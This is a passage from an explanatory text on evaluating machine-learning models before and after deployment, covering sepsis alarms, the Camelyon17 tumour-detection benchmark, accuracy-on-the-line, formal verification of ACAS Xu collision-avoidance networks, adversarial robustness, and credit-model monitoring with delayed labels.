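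A hospital can turn the disagreements over this model into purchasing requirements. AUROC should not be the main one, since it ranged from 0.53 to 0.86 at Tufts for the same model and patients. The hospital should specify a definition of sepsis and count only scores from before the first culture, lactate test or antibiotic order. It should also require a minimum sensitivity across all septic patients, including those with no usable score in the first hour, and a minimum warning time long enough for staff to act. At Tufts, the median warning time was two hours for the cases the alarm caught.

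The limit on false alarms should match how staff will respond to alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, PPV per stay is the right measure. If each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, the hospital should set a maximum number of alerts per shift and a minimum PPV over the next 8 or 12 hours, both measured with muting in place.

These minimums should also hold for each main group of patients. At Tufts, an alarm threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but wrongly flagged almost a third of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it raised few false alarms but caught only 35% of cases, though that figure rests on 54 cases. The alarm would perform very differently in a hospital with many elderly inpatients than in one with a busy emergency department and young patients.

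A hospital cannot get any of these figures from the vendor or from another hospital. Patel and colleagues advise every buyer to run the model silently on its own patients first, to budget for local validation and continued monitoring, and to consider tuning the model. A silent run also yields labels that the alarm has not influenced. The hospital can no longer collect such labels once its staff receive alerts.

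## Tumour detection across five hospitals: testing for shift before deployment

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can first run it silently on its own patients. The developer has to choose a model earlier and can test the candidates only at the few sites available, which don't include most of the hospitals that will use it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets for such tests in *WILDS*. One of them, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue, which indicates that the cancer has spread.

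Pathologists had already outlined the tumours on the slides, so labels were available, but good results at some hospitals reveal little about results at the next one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new one, where guessing would give 50%.

### Five hospitals and ten training runs

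Koh and colleagues cut 50 slides, ten from each hospital, into about 456,000 small square patches. The model decides whether the centre of each patch contains any tumour, as it does in half of them. Three hospitals supplied the training data. The researchers used a fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training. For the final test, they kept the hospital whose images looked most distinctive, to make the test hard.

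A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as its initial weights. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different seeds. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The standard deviation at the fifth was 6.4 percentage points, so a developer who trained the network only once could easily have seen 64% or 77%.

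The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% may overstate the effect of changing hospitals. The 93.2% was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and patches from one slide resemble each other. Some of the drop could therefore come from testing on new slides.

Accuracy could also be lower at the fifth hospital because its images are harder to classify. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The network can therefore learn to classify these images much better, and at least 11.9 points of the loss come from the shift.

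The main cause is probably colour. Laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, and both the stains and the scanners differ between hospitals. Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches within each hospital, so a model gains nothing by recognising which hospital a patch comes from. But colour can still mislead it if, for example, tumour patches at the training hospitals tend to be darker than normal ones. A network that relies on darkness will then raise false alarms at a hospital that stains everything more heavily. Miller and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they randomly altered the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals. Average accuracy at the fifth hospital rose considerably, and the models differed less from one another.

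Koh and colleagues tried three general methods for making models robust that use the hospital labels during training, and none helped. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the statistics of the network's internal features. IRM penalises features for which the best classifier differs between hospitals. Group DRO minimises the loss at the training hospital where it is highest.

| Average accuracy | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
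|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

CORAL had the best average at the training hospitals and tied for the best at the fourth, but it did worst at the fifth. A developer with data from only the first four hospitals would have had good reason to choose it.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

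D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain such results in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training sites. This becomes a problem when those models rely on different cues. In the tissue example, cell shape and colour might separate tumour from normal tissue equally well at three hospitals, while only shape works at the fifth. The developer can't tell from the held-out score whether a model uses shape or colour, so the random seed may determine which kind they get.

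Underspecification differs from a structural fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so the model with the best test score had to use it, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. When a procedure is underspecified, some retrained models may work well elsewhere, but the developer needs a further test to find them.

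D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. On a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUROC varied more between copies than it did on the standard test set. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed predicted probability would therefore have referred different people depending on which copy it used.

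The effect can be much larger for other changes. The researchers also trained 50 copies of a classifier for everyday photographs. Across the copies, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

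Not every task behaves this way. In eight of the ten data sets studied by Koh and colleagues, the standard deviation across seeds averaged 2.0 points before the shift and 2.6 after it. They suggest that training on several sites and using another site to select the model may have limited the problem. A developer can measure the spread by training several copies and testing each under the expected changes. Since hospitals will receive one particular copy, that copy's results matter for release, not the average.

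### Accuracy on the line

For many kinds of shift, accuracy beforehand does predict accuracy afterwards. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. In most of their data sets the models fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift) + b

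Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b depend on the shift. The line explained 99.6% of the variation (R²) for a newly collected version of ImageNet (a standard set of photographs) and 98% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

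Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. The inputs in each of two classes are normally distributed around the class average. The shift multiplies the distance between the two averages by α and the spread around them by γ. For a linear classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy is a signal-to-noise ratio, so the shift multiplies it by the same factor, α/γ, for every such classifier. The shift may also move the averages in a random direction, but with many input dimensions this hardly affects a classifier whose training did not depend on that direction.

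If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 95% falls to about 88%, so the more accurate model stays ahead. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports that three classifiers of aerial photographs also kept the same ranking after a shift. Their accuracies were 98.2%, 98.4% and 98.8% on familiar data and 84.4%, 88.2% and 91.5% on another collection. Three models are too few to establish a line, but the gap between the least and most accurate grew from 0.6 points to about 7.

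Where the line holds, it also provides a baseline for judging attempts to improve robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift, and β is the accuracy expected after the shift from standard models with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. On the line with a slope of 0.7, the expected accuracies after the shift are about 72% and 82%. The first model is about 3 points above the line and the second about 5.5 below it, even though the second is slightly more accurate after the shift.

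A hospital would still prefer the second model if 76% were good enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes accuracy on shifted data. Training on deliberately altered images put models an average of 6.7 points above the line on one set of video frames, but it lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points for one common type of network. Among the techniques they examined, only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness to several natural shifts, and it didn't always do so.

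Comparisons between models with different training data need particular care. If the "before" test resembles one model's training data but not the other's, the distance from a single line may reflect the choice of test rather than a difference in robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, another collection of photographs.

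### Where the line fails

Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions. Across the models that Miller and colleagues trained on it, the line explained only 40% of the variation in accuracy at the fifth hospital. Averaging each model over ten seeds left the figure at 39%, so random variation between seeds cannot fully explain the weak fit. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs reduced the figure to 5%. Altering the colours of the training images raised it to 77%, or 95% after averaging over seeds. However, all of those models were fairly accurate at the training hospitals, and less accurate ones might not follow the same line.

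The small number of slides may also matter. The test set's 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, all stained and scanned in the same way by one hospital, so a confidence interval that treats the patches as independent will be far too narrow. Miller and colleagues imitated this lack of variety by filling a test set with altered copies of a few photographs of things like aeroplanes and cats. The line explained 66% of the variation when there were few distinct images and 94% when there were many.

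Other conditions can break the relation too. In the mathematical model, it holds if the shift enlarges the scatter of the data by the same proportion in every direction, but can fail if the scatter changes shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to photographs. The line explained 93% of the variation when the noise had the same covariance as the images, but 44% when the noise was equal in all directions. Errors in the training labels can reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on satellite images with a misleading cue and wrong labels, the models that fit the training data most closely did worse after the shift. Stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern.

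A developer therefore can't assume that the best model at familiar hospitals will be the best elsewhere. To find out, the developer has to test a range of models at several new hospitals and see whether they rank in the same order.

### Attributing a loss to its cause

When a test shows that a model performs worse at a new site, the remedy depends on the cause. Almansour and Tonguz note that data sets differ in several ways at once, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the effects. If the new site has more patients of a kind the model handles poorly, more training data from such patients may help. If the same readings indicate a different risk there, the developer needs new labels and perhaps new inputs.

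A calculation can separate the effect of a new mix of patients from the effect of changes within patient groups. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% in one group and 20% in another, and the groups make up 80% and 20% of the test data. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At a new hospital, the groups are equally large and the overall error rate is 16%. If the error rate within each group had stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The new mix of patients therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the 8-point increase, and changes within the groups account for the other 3.5.

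In general, with q for a group's share and e for its error rate,

change in error = Σ (q_new − q_old) × e_old + Σ q_new × (e_new − e_old)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is that of changed relations within groups. The split depends on the order of calculation. Suppose the error rates at the new hospital are 6% and 26%, which average to 16%. With the old mix of patients, these rates would give an overall error of 10%, so the changed relations would account for 2 points and the mix for 6. Analysts should report which order they used, or give both results.

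The second sum can also include shifts within groups that are too broad to show them. If one group is "patients over 60" and the new hospital's patients in that group are mostly over 80, the error within the group may rise even though the risk at each age is the same. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer patients in each, and the method can't assign a cause for a group that is missing from the original data.

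Poor performance may also have nothing to do with the shift. Koh and colleagues examined a model that predicted, from records of police stops in New York, whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Its performance differed widely between racial groups and locations. Training models specifically for the groups and places with the worst results did not reduce the gaps, so a shift from the training data could not explain them. Koh and colleagues think the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

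Two benchmarks from 2023 looked for the main cause of accuracy loss under shift in tabular data, such as medical records, surveys and loan files. TableShift, by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, has 15 prediction tasks, each with a shift. Accuracy after the shift was roughly linearly related to accuracy before it, and the loss was strongly related to how much the frequency of the outcome had changed. Methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap, but they lowered accuracy on familiar data. For WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 86,000 model configurations on five data sets and found that the most common kind of shift was a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. They warned that findings from benchmarks dominated by changes in the inputs may not hold when this relation changes.

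These results are compatible because a change in the relation between inputs and outcome can make the outcome more common, and TableShift's finding is a correlation that does not identify the cause. This relation is also more likely to change in tabular data than in images. A patch with tumour cells contains a tumour however the laboratory stains it, but two people with the same income and age may have different risks in different places because the table omits something that affects risk. A developer can often improve a model for tissue images by covering more stains and scanners, while adding more rows from the old site may not help a model for patient or borrower data at all.

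### Models pretrained on many hospitals

Many developers of pathology tools now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on slides from many hospitals, usually without labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. One might expect such broad training to remove the dependence on stains and scanners.

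In 2025, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten public pathology models. For a given image, they took the images with the closest embeddings and compared how many showed the same kind of tissue from another hospital with how many showed different tissue from the same hospital. Only one model had more of the former, and only slightly more. Classifiers' mistakes often occurred because different tissues from the same hospital had similar embeddings. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues later tested 20 models on data from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them, though some were much weaker than others.

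Even when an embedding reveals which hospital a slide came from, the final classifier may ignore that information. The risk of error is greatest when the hospital also predicts the label in the training data. For example, if most of the cancer slides come from one specialist centre, a classifier can score well by recognising that centre's stain. Developers can check for this by balancing the classes within each hospital, as Koh and colleagues did, and by testing the classifier at hospitals whose slides were not used to train it. They should also find out which hospitals supplied the pretraining data, since a supposedly new hospital may already be among them.

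### Estimating how much of deployment the data cover

A test can only measure performance on the conditions it includes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a way to estimate how often a model will meet conditions that its data barely cover. The analyst divides cases into states, such as combinations of tissue type, stain and scanner, and chooses a minimum number of examples, τ. The blind-spot mass is the probability that a future case belongs to a state with fewer than τ examples in the data:

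B_n(τ) = Σ P(x) over all states x with N_n(x) < τ

P(x) is the probability of state x in use, and N_n(x) is the number of times it appears among n samples. With τ = 1, the sum covers only states missing from the data. The analyst can't observe their total probability directly, but the Good–Turing method estimates it as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of states that appear exactly once. The reasoning is that a sample with many such states probably missed many others. If 60 combinations appear once each among 1,000 slides, about 6% of future slides should have a combination that is missing from the data.

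Overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on covered states + B × accuracy on thinly covered states

If the two accuracies are 95% and 70% and B is 20%, overall accuracy is 90%. At a hospital where B is 50%, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%. A developer would have to assume the 70% figure or measure it on the states for which there are few examples.

Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for data from wearable motion sensors, and the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. They take the agreement as evidence of a general problem in machine learning, but it is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the states. When they divided another set of motion data into 78 states instead of 14, by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the blind-spot mass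 rose although the data were the same. With only 275 admissions and many possible diagnoses, most diagnoses will have few examples. A model may also do well on a rare state that resembles a common one.

The reported figures also use each state's observed frequency instead of the Good–Turing estimate. This assigns zero probability to states that never appeared, which Good–Turing is designed to account for. Both calculations assume that the sample comes from the same population as future cases, so a Camelyon17 sample from the first three hospitals would not reveal how the fifth hospital's stain differs. Blind-spot mass is therefore most useful for deciding which slides to collect next within a known set of hospitals, provided that pathologists define the states before anyone sees the result.

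### What to test before release

A pre-deployment test can show that a particular model fails under a particular change, and one clear failure is enough to delay release. Success is harder to interpret. If a developer picks five hospitals at random from all those that will use a model, and the model meets the required standard at every one, it could still fail at up to 45% of hospitals, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45). After 30 successes the limit is about 10%. Hospitals that share data for research are rarely a random sample, so these limits may be too low.

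A developer with a fixed budget for labels should therefore usually spend it on more hospitals and slides rather than more patches from each slide. As with the sepsis alarm, the developer should report results separately for each hospital, because an average can hide poor performance at one site, such as the fifth hospital in Camelyon17.

The test should also resemble the intended use. Half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so accuracy on them is easy to interpret but is a poor guide to PPV on whole slides, where tumour may be rare. Pathologists would need to know how many tumours the model misses per patient and how many normal areas it flags per slide. Tests before release cannot cover a scanner or stain that the hospital introduces later, so the hospital will also need to check incoming images once the model is in use.

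Before then, a hospital can label a small set of its own slides. One added slide raised average accuracy at Camelyon17's fifth hospital by 12 points, but the standard deviation between training runs was still 9.8 points. A hospital should therefore set aside slides from other patients to test the exact model it will use.

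## Aircraft collision avoidance: guarantees against worst-case inputs

Testing a model at more hospitals makes failure at the next one less likely, but the tests cover only a sample of cases. For a small network with a few well-understood inputs, a developer can sometimes prove that no input in a region leads to a wrong decision. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It compares the drone's position and speed with those of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

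The original system uses a table that scores each advisory in each situation, and it chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for current avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. The best-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Together they need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

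*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks of this kind performed as well as the table in simulation. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many encounters would show only that the failure rate is below about 2 per million, at 95% confidence, for encounters like those simulated.

### Proving a property by splitting cases

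Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver for such networks and used it to check ten properties. The third property is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". With distance ρ in feet, direction θ and heading ψ in radians, and speeds v in feet per second, it reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
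then s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right)

Here, s is the score of each advisory. The solver looks for a counterexample, which is an input that meets all the conditions in the first line but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

The hidden units make this search difficult. Each one computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer, then outputs z if z is positive (the unit is active) and 0 otherwise (it is inactive). The output is a linear function of z in either case. Once the solver fixes a case for every unit, the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and the standard simplex method can determine whether any input satisfies them. If no combination of cases has a solution, the property is proved.

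A network with two units illustrates the method. Let y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding the two maximums shows only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the first unit into two cases. If the unit is active, x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the solver proves the bound without splitting the second unit.

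With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, too many to check one by one. Reluplex first looks for a solution without enforcing the max(0, z) rule, then repairs the units that break it, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates the range of z for each unit. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one case is possible. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest.

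The solver took about eight hours to show that the third property held for all 42 networks to which it applied. It ran out of time on the seventh property, and the eighth was false because one network's advice differed from the table's. The second property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

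### Errors the properties do not catch

In the third property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out one clearly wrong piece of advice, but it doesn't show that following the network's advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

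The networks can also satisfy such properties and still differ greatly from the tables they replace. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with their tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was a turn. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because most situations need no turn. The comparison counts any difference as an error, even a weak left turn in place of a strong one, so the low agreement does not necessarily contradict the good results in simulation.

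Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. The eighth holds there, which confirms that the network was at fault. Four others fail for at least two of the five tables, but this conflicts less with the earlier proofs than Boniol and colleagues suggest. Katz and colleagues stated the fifth and seventh properties only for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for those cases satisfies both. The first property limits a score, while the new method stores only the final advice, so the two groups cannot have checked exactly the same statement. Still, when a written requirement and the reference table disagree, a solver can't determine which one is right, so engineers have to decide.

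Binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions, may also make the networks unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues used them to reproduce the table's advice exactly, with 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each table instead of the original 944 MB. The diagrams leave out the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once, which requires combining the scores for each intruder.

### Local robustness, adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy

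Nobody can write a formula for which pixel values make up a pedestrian, so properties like those of ACAS Xu are unavailable for most models. Developers instead ask whether the decision stays the same close to a known case. A model f is locally robust at input x, with radius δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five input points, measuring the size of a change by the largest change in any single input. At three points the advice stayed the same for every change up to 0.1. At the other two it stayed the same for every change up to 0.025, but not for every change up to 0.05.

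For a whole test set, robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right at x and at every permitted x′. Calculating it exactly is often too slow, so researchers report one of two substitutes. Adversarial accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right and for which an attack, meaning a search for a harmful alteration, finds nothing. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no harmful alteration exists. Therefore

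certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail either when no harmful alteration exists or when the search misses one. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 50 of those 90 have a harmful alteration within the permitted distance. Its robust accuracy is 40%. A weak attack that finds alterations for 10 of the 50 gives an adversarial accuracy of 80%, while a strong one that finds them for 45 gives 45%, which is much closer to the robust accuracy.

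Certified accuracy can underestimate robust accuracy because the solver may run out of time before it finds a proof that exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Adding the cases in which the solver ran out of time to the certified ones gives the highest possible robust accuracy.

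| Network | Permitted change per colour value | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Solver timed out | Range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal width | 2 steps of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 2 steps of 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| Normal width | 8 steps of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Wide | 8 steps of 255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |

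For changes of up to 2 steps, the network of normal width has higher certified accuracy than the wide one. The wide network may still be more robust and just harder to verify.

### Overturned claims and standard tests

Weak tests misled researchers for years about how well defences worked. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner achieved a 100% success rate against it with stronger attacks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven of them mainly made harmful alterations harder for attackers to find, but did not remove them. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

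Researchers then agreed that anyone proposing a defence should test it with attacks designed for that defence. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had tried to do this. Developers have little incentive to look hard for weaknesses in their own work, and when an attack fails because of a bug, they can easily credit the defence.

Croce and Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking launched the same year, applies AutoAttack to every model it lists and accepts lower figures if someone finds a stronger attack. It only admits models for which the standard attacks are likely to be informative, which excludes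 some defences that rely on randomness. A common test makes results comparable and exposes careless claims. But its result is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack, and developers can tune a model to do well on a fixed set of attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

Solvers that split units become slow on large networks. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the model at all. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer as the decision. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for each input value. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer under this noise, and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the decision stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

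R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius, measured in straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula holds because moving the input by a distance r moves the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the leading answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises that of the runner-up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two probabilities are equal when r = R.

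With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At that distance, both answers have a probability of 0.5 in the worst case, so either could win the vote.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model's answer on a single clean input. The developer has to estimate pA and pB from samples, so each decision requires many runs of the model, and a certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. More noise increases R if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

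### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Solvers have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove the sixth ACAS Xu property for a single network. In the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Across the 24 benchmarks in the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

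The difficulty of a query depends on the property being checked as well as on the size of the network. The winner solved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of them allowed only one pixel to change. For far smaller networks, it solved 38 of 60 queries that the organisers had chosen to be hard. For networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any property, and the winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries.

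Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one for the winner. Some errors may go unnoticed. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, and the winner for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably still get full marks. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by planting counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

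### What EASA proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). A network that advises a remote pilot would fit this description, but one that steers a drone without human involvement might not. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

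EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this work, bases the proposal on the agency's earlier guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning. In that guidance, EASA asks developers to verify that a trained model is stable and remains robust in adverse conditions. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on formal verification as one way to show this.

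### When worst-case measures are useful

Worst-case measures make the most sense when someone may manipulate the input. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter will look for an alteration that works, however rare it is among ordinary images, so average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk. Worst-case measures also make sense when a single error could be catastrophic and the inputs are physical quantities with known limits. One of the competition's benchmarks, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some of its queries check whether the estimate stays within bounds when 2 to 16 sensor readings are off by 5% to 40%. An engineer can compare those error percentages with the accuracy of real sensors.

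For images, the permitted changes rarely correspond to anything that happens in practice. A standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each ranges from 0 to 1, brightening them all by 1/255 moves the image by a distance of 1.52, more than twice the radius of 0.64 in the example above. Hardly anyone would notice, yet the certificate doesn't cover this change. A new stain at another hospital changes the colours far more. Another competition benchmark tests whether a robot's vision still works when the camera moves slightly, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre.

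Robustness of this kind can also reduce ordinary accuracy. The networks in the table above that were trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classify only about 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same task. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a system under attack. The developer of a tumour detector that nobody is trying to fool would do better to put the effort into gathering slides from more hospitals.

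Some researchers try to prove that models can handle more natural changes to their inputs. In one benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the solver checks that the classifier correctly reads every version within a given range. Six tools answered all 72 queries. Ladner and colleagues note that such real-world shifts have received less study than small changes to individual pixels. The proof covers only the variations that the second network can generate, so the developer still needs real examples to check whether people's handwriting varies in the same way.

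## Consumer loans: monitoring when outcomes arrive months late

Credit models estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and lenders use the estimate to decide whom to approve and how much interest to charge. Lenders cannot list the possible borrowers in the way engineers can list the distances and speeds at which two aircraft may meet, and they learn only slowly whether their predictions were right. Under a common definition, given in *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025), borrowers default if they have a payment 90 days overdue within 12 months after receiving the money. Even a model trained on the newest complete labels therefore relies on year-old data when it is first used.

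### Late and missing outcomes

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a month, and in January borrowers with the same income and debts become more likely to default. By the time the lender has complete labels for the January loans, it has made about 120,000 loans on the old assumptions. There may also be too few labels to show whether the model is still accurate. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% and checks after 12 months whether about five have defaulted. With so few customers, anything from one to nine defaults would be consistent with an accurate model.

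Some labels never arrive because a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants with low credit scores, all 300 of them people with long-standing jobs, and 5% of the 300 default. The lender can't use that rate to estimate how many of the other 700 would have defaulted. If it later tightens its rules, it stops observing repayment for the people it newly rejects, so it can't find out whether the tightening was necessary.

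Reject inference methods estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, usually from approved applicants with similar records. These methods work only if rejected applicants would have behaved like their approved counterparts, which nobody can check from the approved loans. A lender can observe some of the missing outcomes directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject. If the lender makes 200 such loans of $5,000, a quarter of them default and it loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the labels cost $150,000, less the interest from those who repay. Borrowers who default are also harmed, which limits how many of these loans a lender should make.

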